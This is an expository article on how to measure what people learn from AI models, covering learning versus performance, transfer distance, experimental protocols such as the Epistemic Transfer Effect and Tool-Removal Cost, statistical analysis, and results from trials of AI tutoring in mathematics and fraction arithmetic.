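# How much of an AI model's knowledge people can absorb, and how to measure it

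## What does it mean for a model to pass its knowledge to a person?

Knowledge transfer from an AI model to a person is how much more the person can do without the model because of what the model conveyed. Suppose a student who is stuck on a quadratic equation types it into a chatbot, reads the worked solution and hands in a correct answer. Her homework doesn't show whether she learned to solve such equations herself. A week later, she meets a similar equation in an exam, where she can't use the chatbot. If she solves it, and would have failed had she never used the chatbot, the model has passed some knowledge to her. If she gets stuck at the same step as before, the model solved the homework problem for her and she learned nothing from it.

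The chatbot in this case is a language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and replies to users with new text. Many recent language models are reasoning models, which write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. If a user can see the trace, it is one possible way for the model's knowledge to reach them, along with the explanations the model gives on request.

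The student's assisted performance is how well she does while the chatbot is open, and her unaided performance is how well she does on new problems once it is gone. The two can move in opposite directions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) summarises a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Access to a tutor built on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, raised scores on practice problems by 48%. On a later exam without AI, the same students scored 17% lower than students who had never had the tutor. This is one trial in one school subject, and Fan also reports a trial in which unaided scores rose, but it is enough to show that unaided performance can't be inferred from assisted performance.

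### A relation with four terms

Unlike a model's size, the amount it can teach depends on at least four things: the model itself, the learner, the tasks on which the learner is later tested, and the time the model and learner have together.

The learner matters because the same explanation can be obvious to one person and useless to another. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people could learn chess ideas from a machine, with top grandmasters as the pupils. Part of the reasoning for that choice comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who described a zone between what a learner can do alone and what they can do with a more capable partner. An idea beyond a club player's zone may fall inside a grandmaster's. Time also matters. Someone with an afternoon and a chance to ask follow-up questions may understand an explanation that they couldn't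 follow in five minutes.

Learning from a model also depends on the system that presents it and on the user. Fan separates the condition a system sets, such as giving full answers or only hints, from the share of the thinking the user does. A student can click through hints without thinking, and a student who receives a full answer can check every line of it. Two people using the same model through the same interface may therefore learn quite different things.

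Fan writes K0 for a person's unaided capability before a period of use and K1 for the unaided capability afterwards. Both come from tests with the tool removed, and they take in how well the person retains the material and copes with new problems. The change is

ΔK = K1 − K0

Suppose, using invented figures, that the student scores 40% before a month with the chatbot and 65% after it, so that ΔK is 25 points. Some of that gain came from her lessons and other homework during the month, and some came from taking the first test. *A Special Issue Introduction* (Little and Bjork, 2026), an overview of research on learning, explains that recalling an answer usually strengthens memory of it more than rereading it does. Now suppose that similar students who had no chatbot and no extra practice rose from 40% to 50%. Compared with them, the chatbot added 15 points. Suppose that another similar group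 spent the same hours on practice problems without AI and reached 70%. Compared with that group, the chatbot's effect was a loss of 5 points, even though her score rose over the month.

The size of a gain depends on the alternative activity it is measured against, called the comparator. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) includes the comparator in its definition of transfer, which it applies to tools that help people judge whether claims are true. Transfer is the change that earlier use of such a tool makes to people's later judgments of new claims, without the tool and after a delay, relative to a stated comparator. Using new claims rules out memory of an old verdict, and the delay rules out effects that fade within the hour. Trattner bases two measures on this definition. The Epistemic Transfer Effect (ETE) compares people's delayed unaided performance after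 different kinds of practice, and Tool-Removal Cost (TRC) compares their present performance with and without the tool.

Trattner also warns against reading too much into a bad result. A group that scores below people who practised alone has learned less than they did, but it hasn't necessarily lost skill it once had. A good result can also have more than one explanation. If students with a chatbot improve more than students without one, the chatbot's explanations may have helped, or the chatbot may have made the work more pleasant, so that they did more of it. Researchers can measure the chatbot's overall effect by assigning it randomly, but they need further evidence, such as a record of how long each group practised, to tell whether the gain came from what the model conveyed.

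### Doing well and learning

Psychologists distinguished learning from success during practice long before chatbots existed. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews that work. It uses "performance" to mean what an observer can measure during practice or just afterwards, which rises and falls for temporary reasons. Learning is the lasting change that lets a person remember the material much later and use it in other settings.

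Learning can happen without showing in performance. In a classic 1930 experiment, Tolman and Honzik put three groups of rats into a maze every day for 17 days. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and the third found it only from the eleventh day on. Until then, the third group made as many errors as the rats that never found food. Once the food appeared, its errors immediately dropped to about the level of the rats that always found it. The third group had been learning the maze all along but had lacked a reason to show it. In Soderstrom and Bjork's human example, a newcomer to a city rides the bus to work every day and doesn't discover that she knows the route until the morning she has to drive.

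The reverse case, in which people do well in practice but keep little of what they learned, matters more for AI. Little and Bjork describe an experiment in which people studied English and French word pairs in either small or large blocks. The small blocks led to good scores sooner, but that advantage was gone by a delayed test. Learners are poor at noticing this. In another experiment in the same overview, people studied the styles of several painters, with the paintings either grouped by painter or mixed together. Most participants learned better from the mixed order, but most believed the grouped order had taught them more.

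In all these studies, the learner did the practice herself. When a model helps, it does part of the work, so a correct answer is weaker evidence of learning than it would be in a maze or a vocabulary drill. The painting experiment suggests that a student's feeling that she now understands quadratics is not much better evidence. So a company that surveys user satisfaction or counts finished assignments has not measured K1.

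### How far the new task lies from the old one

In psychology, "transfer" has an older meaning, which is a person applying what they learned in one situation to a different one. Knowledge transfer from a model to a person needs some of this too, because the person has to face tasks that the model did not already solve. The transfer distance is how different those tasks are.

Psychologists call transfer near when the situation in which a person uses knowledge is much like the one in which they learned it, and far when the two differ a good deal. The difference is a matter of degree, and situations can differ in several ways. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (Barnett and Ceci, 2002) argues that a century of dispute over whether far transfer happens remained unresolved because researchers were comparing different kinds of transfer. It describes transfer along nine dimensions. Three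 concern what a person carries over, such as the type of skill and the demands on memory. The other six concern the context: the field of knowledge, the physical place, the time that has passed, the purpose, the social setting, and the mode (for example, listening to a lecture or answering written questions).

*Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, gives the example of a student who learns basic genetics in an autumn course and, over the winter break, talks with a relative about the chance that the relative's child will have brown eyes. The field of knowledge is nearly the same and little time has passed, but the place and purpose have changed, and the mode has changed from exam questions to conversation. Any of these changes may keep her from applying the genetics, even if she knows it well.

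Transfer can also be far between ideas that seem close. The same review contrasts two experiments on whether practice at recalling material helps people use it elsewhere. In Butler's experiment, students successfully applied what they had learned about bat wings to a new aircraft design. In the experiment by Wooldridge and colleagues, practice did not help students get from one idea to another within a single section of a textbook chapter on evolution. The review considers the second transfer much farther in terms of knowledge, even though the two ideas were related in topic and appeared close together. So when an experiment on AI tutoring tests students "on the same topic", the test may require a lot of transfer or very little. Barnett and Ceci argue more generally that a single figure for the size of far transfer makes no sense.

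*Transfer* also breaks the process into three steps. A person has to recognise that something she already knows is relevant to the new problem, recall it correctly, then apply it. A student who pastes a whole problem into a chatbot can skip all three. She may get a clear explanation of how to complete the square and still not recognise, in the exam, that a question calls for it. Novices are especially likely to miss this kind of connection. The review cites work by Chi and colleagues in which experts sorted physics problems by the principle behind them, while beginners sorted them by surface features.

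### What the machine knows and people do not

The examples so far have covered knowledge that many people already have. Schut and colleagues are interested in knowledge that people don't have. They draw two overlapping sets, H for what humans know and M for what a machine knows. Here, a machine "knows" something only in the sense that it carries information it can use to do a task. M ∩ H is what both know, H − M is what only people know, and M − H is what only the machine knows.

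Their usual example from M − H is move 37, from a match of the board game Go between Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's move surprised Lee and the commentators, and players still discuss it.

Not every superhuman result comes from something in M − H that a person could learn. Schut and colleagues list three sources of superhuman ability: computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not have. They count only the last two as superhuman knowledge. If a program wins because it examines far more positions than any player could, there may be no idea to pass on. In practice the three sources are hard to separate, since a strong chess program both searches and evaluates positions.

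H can stand for everything humanity knows or for what one person knows. Quadratic equations are in M ∩ H when H is humanity's knowledge, but they are outside our student's H until she learns them. Nearly all research on AI tutoring is about this personal gap, between what the model knows and what one person knows. A good textbook or a human teacher could also close that gap, so it matters a great deal what the AI tutor is compared with. No textbook or human teacher covers what the model knows and humanity does not, so a person who cannot learn it from the model would have to discover it independently. Results about one gap do not carry over to the other without further argument.

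Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task and contains no irrelevant information. For example, someone who has grasped the concept of a beak can use it to pick out birds. To test a concept, they teach it to another agent and check whether it helps that agent do the task. They applied this test to AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, before showing chess positions to four grandmasters.

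### Knowing more than one can tell

A model may have knowledge that a person could use but no way to put it into words. The same happens with human skills. Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." His first example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist knows how to keep her balance but usually cannot explain how she does it. She may even believe a wrong theory of it and still ride well.

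Polanyi's explanation is that when we do something skilled, we attend to the whole and rely on the parts without attending to them. A batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball misses the stroke. Recognition works the same way. We know a friend's face at a glance, but any description we can give of it would fit millions of other people. Polanyi mentions that the British police of his day kept a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the police used the result only as one clue among others.

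Polanyi also argues that a teacher's words never convey the whole of a skill. This is his reply to the objection that people must be able to tell what they know, since they teach skills to others. The pupil has to work out the rest by her own effort, and if she succeeds, she has discovered something the teacher was unable to say. A medical student can memorise the symptoms of a disease from a book, but she will not recognise the disease until she has practised at the bedside with someone who can.

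*tacit knowledge* (2020), an essay on Polanyi's idea, points out that "tacit" is a negative notion, so what counts as tacit depends on what one accepts as telling. AlphaZero's knowledge is tacit on any reading, because the program produces moves and has no language. The case of a language model is less clear. It produces explanations fluently, and some may be quite accurate. But its knowledge is stored in billions of numerical settings that training adjusted to improve its outputs, and nothing in that process guarantees that an explanation lists what really led to the answer. Polanyi's account of attention has no obvious counterpart here. Still, much as with people, a correct answer does not prove that a usable account of it exists in words.

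A model has two advantages over a human expert. The first is that researchers can inspect its internal numbers, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero. Polanyi would probably have compared this to the motion studies of his time, which broke a skill into its component movements. He thought these studies were useful for training but always incomplete, because the pupil still had to learn how to put the movements together. The second is that a model can keep supplying examples long after a human teacher would tire, which matters if pupils learn by practice what they cannot learn from description. So people may still be able to learn what a model cannot state, though more slowly than they would from an explanation.

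### What knowledge transfer is not

Several other things that happen between people and models look like knowledge transfer, and studies of them often turn up in the same discussions.

Trust is the most common substitute for measuring what a person has learned from a model. But a person may come to rely on a model more while learning nothing from it, or learn enough to rely on it less. Trattner cites an experiment by Liao and Sundar in which giving people a way to check a misleading assistant's claims lowered their trust in the assistant, whether checking was optional or required. This result doesn't show how well the same people would judge new claims a month later.

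Persuasion can lead a person to false beliefs as well as true ones. Even when a belief is true, the person may not understand why. If a chatbot persuades someone not to believe a false headline, that person is right about that headline but may be no better at judging the next one.

The joint score is the accuracy of the person and the model working together. Many evaluations of AI tools report it, which is reasonable because an employer or a patient may care about nothing else. But like the student's homework, it is not a good measure of teaching, because it can rise simply when the model is good and the person passes its answers along.

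Distillation is a technique for training one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another. Knowledge passes from teacher to learner, and the learner can then work without the teacher. But because the learner is a program, engineers can train it on millions of examples, adjust its internal numbers directly, and wipe it and start again if the result disappoints. A person has only a few hours to learn, forgets things, and brings habits of her own. Text that improves a small model may not help her at all, so success in distillation is at best weak evidence of what people could learn.

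### Why supervision depends on it

The question also matters to researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Much of their work assumes that a person can judge whether what a system did was right. That gets harder as systems take on work their supervisors could not do themselves, a problem the field calls scalable oversight.

An engineer may have to approve a change that a model proposes to security software. If she understands why the model proposed it, she can ask whether the reason is a good one and whether it holds in a case the model overlooked. Otherwise, she can reject the change or defer to the model, perhaps because of its track record. People can sometimes check a result without understanding it. For example, a computer can verify a formal proof line by line or run tests on software. But somebody still has to judge whether the proof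 was of the right theorem and whether the tests covered what matters, and there may be no such check for a medical plan or a policy recommendation.

A supervisor who has been persuaded without understanding the work is worse off than one who knows she is lost, because the persuaded supervisor will approve the work with confidence. A supervisor also needs to handle new cases on her own, including some very different from anything the model has explained to her, because the next change will be different from the one she is reviewing now.

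## How can an experiment separate what a person learned from what the model did for them?

Trattner's definition of transfer requires a comparison condition and a delayed test on new items, without the tool. He includes these in a full protocol for fact-checking tools, and doesn't claim to have invented any of its steps. Most of the protocol also applies to problem solving. For example, a school could use it to test whether a chatbot teaches students to solve quadratic equations.

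### Before anyone practises

The school needs a large pool of problems, divided into separate sets for a first test, the practice sessions and a final test. If the final test repeats a problem that the chatbot solved for a student, her correct answer may show only that she remembers the solution. This is called answer leakage, and renaming a variable from x to t doesn't prevent it. Trattner recommends using software to check the sets for overlap in wording and meaning, then having a person review them.

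The sets also have to be equally hard. Suppose the students average 40% on the first test and 55% on the last. They may have improved, or the last test may have been easier. The school can guard against this by giving half the students set A first and set B last, and the other half the reverse. Trying the problems on other students beforehand also helps, because a problem that almost everyone or almost no one solves can't reveal a difference between groups.

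The school must also choose the transfer distance, which is how much the test problems differ from the practice problems. Trattner sorts test items into near, intermediate and far. For quadratics, a near problem might be another bare equation with new numbers, an intermediate one might ask for the sides of a field, and a far one might ask for the lowest point of a cost curve in economics. Each level needs several different problems, because a single question shows only how students handle that question, even if a hundred of them answer it. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) is about near transfer, so its participants did a game-like task with an AI assistant and then a similar task alone.

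Every student then takes the first test without the chatbot. The school uses these baseline scores to adjust for differences in starting ability, and to check later whether the students who dropped out were mostly weak ones. Taking a test is also practice, so every group has to take it under the same conditions.

### Who practises with what

The school randomly assigns each student a way of practising. Trattner proposes four groups. The first uses an AI tool that gives its verdict straight away. The second uses an AI tool that shows evidence and asks for the person's own judgment before revealing its verdict. The third practises on comparable items without AI, and the fourth spends the same amount of time on an unrelated activity, also without AI. In the school, the four groups could get, respectively, a chatbot that prints full solutions, a chatbot that asks for an attempt first, a textbook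 with an answer key, and a history lesson.

If students could choose their own group, the ones who chose the chatbot might be weaker at algebra to begin with. A logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) illustrates the problem. People asked for AI help more often when it cost less, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. Asking may have harmed their learning, or people who were struggling may have asked more often and would have done worse anyway. Comparing people who asked with people who didn't can't show which explanation is right, because they weren't randomly assigned to ask.

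For the same reason, the school should compare everyone it assigned to each group, including any students in the chatbot groups who never open the chatbot. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat comparison. It estimates the effect of giving students access to the chatbot, which may be smaller than the effect of using it.

Some studies have no comparison group. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) and Trattner discuss a study by Rani and colleagues in which people talked with an AI about doubtful claims over four weeks. Their accuracy at judging new claims without the AI fell during that time. The AI may have made them worse, but they may also have grown bored, or the later claims may have been harder. Another group judging the same claims for four weeks without an AI would have helped distinguish these explanations.

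The groups should also differ, as far as possible, only in what is being tested. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment on fraction arithmetic, showed everyone the correct solution after each of ten practice problems, including the group that had no AI. If only the AI group had seen the solutions, its advantage might have come from them rather than from the AI. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors* controls how often its assistant is right, so that people who happen to get a run of good answers don't distort the results. This makes the comparison cleaner, but Trattner points out that an experiment with an assistant that is always correct can't show how people learn from one that makes mistakes.

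The right comparison group depends on the decision the experiment is meant to inform. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review of experiments with students, includes only studies with random assignment, an unassisted test and a group without AI. It excludes comparisons with human tutoring or structured hints. This makes the results easier to average, but a school can't use the average to decide whether to buy a chatbot or hire a tutor.

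### Taking the model away

For the final test, the school removes the chatbot and anything that could do the same job. In mathematics, that includes other chatbots and apps that solve equations from a photograph. The school should say whether students may use a calculator or formula sheet, since a test with a formula sheet measures a different ability from one without.

Hidden use of AI can spoil this step. Fan describes an analysis by Rismanchian and colleagues of 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. After the release of ChatGPT, students spent less time on the kinds of problem that AI could answer for them. Their scores fell on supervised tests of what they had retained, but rose on unsupervised work. This isn't a randomised comparison, so other changes may have contributed. Still, if our school let students take the final test at home, it could easily measure assisted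 performance a second time. Supervising the test is better than excluding students who get caught, because students who practised with a chatbot may be more likely to cheat, and removing them would leave the groups no longer comparable.

The test also has to come late enough for short-lived memory to fade. Trattner suggests a gap of 7 to 14 days, but adds that a test after one week doesn't show what people will remember after several months. *Verification Learning Theory* calls for a delay of months. In the fraction experiment, the six test problems came straight after practice, so it provides little evidence about retention. A school could test its students after a week and again after three months, but the earlier test would give them extra practice, which might raise their scores at three months.

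A longer delay usually means that more people drop out. Suppose two groups of 100 students would both average 60% on the delayed algebra test if everyone took it. Everyone in the other group returns, but 20 students in the chatbot group who would have scored 40% don't. The remaining 80 average 65%, so the chatbot appears to have raised scores by five points when it had no effect. Dropout can bias the result even when both groups lose the same number of students, because one may lose its weakest students and the other its busiest. The school can compare the baseline scores of those who stayed and those who left, and calculate how low the missing students' scores would have to be to change the conclusion. It can also recruit extra students at the start, 25% more than it needs at the end if it expects 80% to return.

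### Two comparisons

The final test gives the Epistemic Transfer Effect (ETE). Trattner's formula, with the averaging written simply as E, is

ETE(c, k; τ, d, b, q) = E[ Yᵢⱼ(c, q; τ, b) − Yᵢⱼ(k, q; τ, b) ]

Y is 1 if person i answers item j correctly in the delayed test and 0 if not. The letter c stands for practice with the model, and k for the comparator. Both sides of the comparison must have the same delay τ, transfer distance d, resources b allowed in the test, and policy q for any tests or feedback during the delay. E is the average over the people and items that the experiment is meant to represent.

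A student who has practised with the chatbot can't also take the test as if she had practised without it, so no one can observe the difference inside the brackets for a single person. Random assignment lets the school estimate the average difference, because the comparator group shows roughly how the chatbot group would have done without the chatbot. The school still can't tell a parent that the chatbot added ten points to her daughter's score.

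The formula also works for items that aren't factual claims. For the school, each item is an equation, and Y is 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. Teachers can replace the 0 and 1 with marks to give partial credit for a correct method, as long as they use the same marking scheme for every group.

Tool-Removal Cost (TRC) comes from a short extra test, or probe, right after practice:

TRC(c; π, b) = E[ Yᵢⱼ(c, H, 1; b) − Yᵢⱼ(c, H, 0; b) ]

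Here Y is accuracy on the probe, 1 means that the tool is available for that item, and 0 means that it isn't. H is the person's history up to that point, and π is the rule that determines when she gets the tool. Both terms refer to people who have had the same practice, so the terms differ only in whether the tool is available now. The school can estimate TRC most simply by tossing a coin for each probe problem to decide whether the chatbot is on or off.

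Trattner uses a study by his own group to show what goes wrong without the coin. After practising with an AI tool, people judged four health claims with its help and then four without it. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 69.2% in one group of participants and from 92.1% to 64.3% in another. These drops can't be attributed to losing the tool alone, because the unassisted claims always came last. Tiredness could have made the drops larger, and practice on the earlier claims could have made them smaller, so the study didn't measure TRC.

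Another difficulty is that the probe gives students extra practice with the chatbot, since they solve its problems with the chatbot on. A large experiment can give the probe to a random half of each group and estimate ETE from the other half. A small experiment may have to omit the probe and measure only ETE.

Despite its name, TRC doesn't measure skill loss or dependence. A student who learned nothing from the chatbot would have a large TRC if the chatbot is good at algebra, and so could a student who learned a great deal, if the chatbot is still much better than she is.

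In a hypothetical example from Trattner, people score 70% on a delayed test after practice with AI, 70% after active practice without it, and 60% after no additional practice. The TRC is 20 points. The ETE is 0 compared with active practice and +10 points compared with no additional practice.

In our school, these numbers would mean that the chatbot taught the students something, but no more than the textbook did. The 0 matters to a head teacher choosing between the two, and the +10 matters to a student who would otherwise not practise at all. TRC measures only how much better students who have practised with the chatbot do while it is on, so the 20 points don't help with either decision. They also don't show how well the students did, since the scores could be 90% with the chatbot and 70% without, or 60% and 40%. Trattner uses the term "verification on loan" when a tool gives a present benefit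 but an equal delayed score. The label applies only relative to active practice, because the same tool produced a gain relative to no practice.

### How certain the result is

Suppose there are 100 students in each group, and each answers a single problem in the final test. 70% of the chatbot group and 60% of the no-practice group get it right. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance from one such experiment to another, is

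√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.067

The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about −3 to +23 points. The result is consistent with a chatbot that does slight harm or one that helps a great deal. The school would need about 173 students in each group for an observed gain of 10 points to have an interval that just excludes zero.

The comparison with active practice is harder to interpret. Both groups scored 70%, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −13 to +13 points. Either method could be a good deal better, so the result doesn't show that the chatbot teaches as well as the textbook. A nonsignificant difference means only that the data don't rule out zero, and a small enough experiment will hardly ever rule it out.

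To show that two methods are practically equivalent, the school has to decide beforehand what difference is too small to matter. If it chooses 5 points, a standard equivalence test requires the 90% interval to lie between −5 and +5. With 100 students per group, the interval here is about −11 to +11. Narrowing it enough would take about 455 students per group, even if the two groups came out exactly equal.

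Trattner's own study was inconclusive. It began with 552 people and compared two AI interfaces; 474 of them took a test of sixteen new claims after a median of eight days. The odds ratio between the interfaces was 0.791, with a 95% interval from 0.624 to 1.002. A ratio of 1 means no difference, so the data were consistent with anything from practically no difference to odds of a correct answer more than a third lower with one interface than with the other. An equivalence test with limits of 5 points was also inconclusive, so nobody knows yet whether the interfaces differ. Many other studies probably have inconclusive results that the researchers don't acknowledge. Fan cites a review of 56 studies in which only 21% met minimum requirements for statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect that is really there.

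Asking each student more questions helps, but less than getting the same number of answers from different students. Suppose each of the 100 students in a group answers sixteen problems, for 1,600 answers per group. A student who is good at algebra will tend to get most of her sixteen right, so her later answers add less information than her first. If answers from the same student have a correlation of 0.2, a figure chosen only for illustration, then the 1,600 answers give about as much information as 400 independent ones, and the interval around a 10-point gain is about +3 to +17. If the school treated all 1,600 answers as independent, it would get an interval of +7 to +13, which is too narrow.

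The problems are a sample too. If the chatbot explains factorising well and word problems badly, and the test happens to contain a lot of factorising, the result may be right for those sixteen problems but wrong for quadratics in general. The solution is to use more problems, since adding students would still test only those sixteen.

A mixed-effects model deals with both kinds of variation at once. Each student answers many problems and many students answer each problem, so statisticians say that the effects of persons and items are crossed. Trattner suggests a model that, in a simple case with two groups and two transfer distances, looks like this:

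logit Pr(Yᵢⱼ = 1) = β₀ + β₁Cᵢ + β₂Dⱼ + β₃CᵢDⱼ + γXᵢ + uᵢ + vⱼ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that student i solves problem j. C is 1 if she practised with the chatbot and 0 if she had the comparator, D is 1 for a far problem and 0 for a near one, and X is her baseline score. The term β₃ lets the chatbot's effect differ between near and far problems. The last two terms allow for students who are better or worse than their baseline scores predict, and for problems that are easier or harder than others at the same distance. If the chatbot might help more on some problems than on others, the school can add a separate chatbot effect for each problem, provided the test has enough problems to estimate how much these effects vary.

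The coefficients are in log-odds, which few teachers or parents can interpret, so the school should convert them to percentage points. To estimate ETE, it should use the statistical model to predict each student's chance of success under each kind of practice, average the chances for each kind, and subtract one average from the other. Averaging the log-odds before converting them gives the wrong answer. For example, if one student has a 50% chance of solving a problem and another has a 95% chance, their average chance is 72.5%, but averaging their log-odds first gives 81%.

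### What share of the model's knowledge got across?

An ETE of 6 points may be a lot if there were only 10 points to gain, and little if there were 50. Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, faced a similar difficulty when he compared physics courses whose students had started at very different levels. He divided the average gain of each class by the most it could have gained:

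normalised gain = (post − pre) / (100 − pre)

Normalised gain is the share of the available points that a class gains. A class that goes from 40% to 55% gains 15 of a possible 60 points, and one that goes from 80% to 85% gains 5 of a possible 20, so both have a normalised gain of 0.25. Hake collected results from 62 courses with 6,542 students. The average normalised gain was 0.23 in the 14 traditional courses, which relied mainly on lectures, and 0.48 in the 48 courses where students discussed problems and got immediate feedback. Normalised gain was almost uncorrelated with a class's starting score (+0.02), while ordinary gain had a clear negative correlation (−0.49). This made normalised gain useful for comparing strong classes with weak ones, though Hake called it a "rough measure".

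It is possible to build a measure of the share absorbed in the same way. The score of a control group takes the place of the first test, and the model's own score on the same problems takes the place of 100:

share absorbed = (taught people − controls) / (model − controls)

Suppose a model solves 90% of the test problems. A week later, people who practised with it solve 52% of them without it, and controls solve 46%. The share absorbed is (52 − 46) / (90 − 46), or about 14%. This measure is illustrative rather than established, and it has serious weaknesses.

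The share depends heavily on the scores of the model and the controls, as some variations on the example show:

| Model's score | Controls | Taught people | Gain | Share absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 46% | 52% | 6 points | 14% |
| 98% | 46% | 52% | 6 points | 12% |
| 70% | 46% | 52% | 6 points | 25% |
| 50% | 46% | 52% | 6 points | 150% |

People learned the same amount in every row, yet the weakest model appears to teach far better than the others. The 150% is possible because people can learn to solve problems that the model gets wrong. Even in the first row, some of the 6 points may come from such problems, so the 14% isn't strictly a share of what the model knows.

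The share also depends on the comparison group. If people who practised without the model scored 55%, the share measured against them would be about −9%, which makes no sense as a share. The share is also very uncertain in small experiments. With 100 people per group and one problem each, the 95% interval for the 6-point gain runs from about −8 to +20 points. Even if the distance between the model and the controls were known exactly, the interval for the share would run from −18% to +45%.

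Hake's formula brings other weaknesses. McKagan, Sayre and Madsen (2016) point out in *Normalized gain* that a course looks better if its weakest students leave before the final test, and some American community colleges lose up to half of their students. Studies also disagree on whether well-prepared classes get higher normalised gains. Some researchers calculate each student's gain and then average the gains, which can change the result by up to 10%. The share absorbed can't be calculated this way, because a person who practised with the model has no control score of her own.

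McKagan and colleagues describe effect size as an alternative. It is the difference between averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, a measure of how widely people differ. If the standard deviation in our example were 20 points, the effect size would be 6 / 20, or 0.3. It would be the same in every row of the table because the calculation doesn't use the model's score. Effect size is therefore a safer way to compare how well two models teach, though it doesn't measure how much knowledge was left to pass on. Anyone who reports a share absorbed should also report the three scores used to calculate it.

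### Scores for a person and a model together

Much research on people and AI measures how well they perform as a team. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the studies in a large review of such work and found that participants typically took part in a single session. That leaves them little time to learn and gives researchers no chance to test what participants retained.

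A joint score can still be informative. *ChatBench* is a dataset of answers to 396 test questions from AI models alone, from people alone, and from people in conversation with a model. The accuracy of a model alone did not predict the accuracy of people using it. So a model's score on a standard test isn't enough to predict how well people will do with its help, let alone what they will be able to do later without it.

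In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) measure joint performance more carefully, using item response theory. This is a family of statistical models, common in educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the person's ability and the question's difficulty. It also works for AI models, and a Stanford AIMS Lab textbook uses it to describe their ability. Because the method estimates difficulty separately, getting harder questions doesn't make a person look less able.

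Riedl and Weidmann estimate two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with an AI. They used data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without AI help. Accuracy was 29 percentage points higher with GPT-4o than without help, and 23 points higher with Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, report that people's ability to answer questions alone differs from their ability to answer them with the AI. A statistical model that treated these as separate abilities predicted answers better than one with a single ability, and the difference was about five times its standard error. People who were good at working out what someone else knows or believes did better with the AI, but no better alone.

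Riedl and Rosas also argue that people weren't simply copying the AI's answers, because they improved even on questions the AI couldn't solve by itself. That is decent evidence, though an AI that gets a question wrong may still supply a useful fact or a first step.

These results are joint scores, so they are not evidence of learning. Riedl and Weidmann also found that people with lower solo ability got the largest boost from the AI. This shows only that they had more to gain from having it at hand, not that AI teaches weaker students best. The 29 points are closer to a TRC than to an ETE.

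The same statistical method could measure knowledge transfer if researchers estimated each person's solo ability before practice and again after a delay, then compared the change with that of a randomly assigned control group. Unlike a comparison of plain percentages, this method would not require the two tests to be equally hard, provided the researchers had put all the problems on one scale of difficulty.

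## What can people do alone after working with a model?

In most randomised trials so far, people who worked with an AI model did worse on a later test without it than people who never had it. One trial found the opposite, and another found no detectable difference. These results are evidence of what people learned, unlike the joint scores of a person and a model working together. But many of the tests came within minutes of practice, and the Epistemic Transfer Effect (ETE) requires a delayed test.

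### Scores that fell when the model went away

Bastani and colleagues ran their high-school mathematics trial in Turkey. According to an early version of their paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the AI sessions covered about 15% of the curriculum in each of three grades. The 17% drop in exam scores was among students who had GPT Base, a plain chat window running GPT-4. Other students had GPT Tutor, which used the same model. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* explains that GPT Tutor included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A control group practised with its textbook and other ordinary materials.

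GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127%, far more than GPT Base did, but there was little or no sign of this gain on the exam. The GPT Tutor students did not score detectably lower than the control group, and the paper's abstract doesn't report that they scored higher.

The trial can't separate the effect of giving hints instead of answers from the effect of giving more accurate help, so it doesn't show that hints are harmless and answers are harmful. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, from the psychology news site PsyPost, reports that chat logs showed most GPT Base students simply asking for the answer, which was right only 51% of the time. A student who copied it skipped the thinking and had roughly an even chance of copying a mistake. GPT Tutor gave hints, but the teachers' input may also have made its help more accurate, which would fit its much larger effect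 on practice scores.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which American adults solved fraction problems. In the first experiment, everyone solved 12 problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar and others alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone tried three more problems. People who'd had the assistant got 57% right and skipped 20%, while the control group got 74% right and skipped 11%. Wrong answers from the assistant are a less likely cause of this gap, because the researchers had given it the correct solution to every problem.

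That gap is probably too big. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people with the assistant could pass this check by copying its answers. In total, exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the control group probably lost more of its weakest members. For a second experiment, the researchers screened people on a pretest without AI, and the gap among the remaining 585 people shrank to 71% with prior AI help against 77% without. A third experiment used reading questions modelled on the SAT, an American college entrance test. Among the 168 people who remained, the scores were 76% with prior AI help and 89% without.

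It isn't clear that the people in the AI groups had learned less. Skipped problems counted as wrong, so up to 9 of the 17 points in the first experiment could come from people who didn't try. Their pay didn't depend on their answers, so they lost no money by skipping. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder. This effect could be gone by the next morning. The researchers tested people straight away and acknowledge they don't know how long it lasts.

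The fraction test was also very similar to the practice problems, and one of its three problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had appeared among them. The participants were adults who had presumably studied fractions at school, so they were mostly refreshing an old skill.

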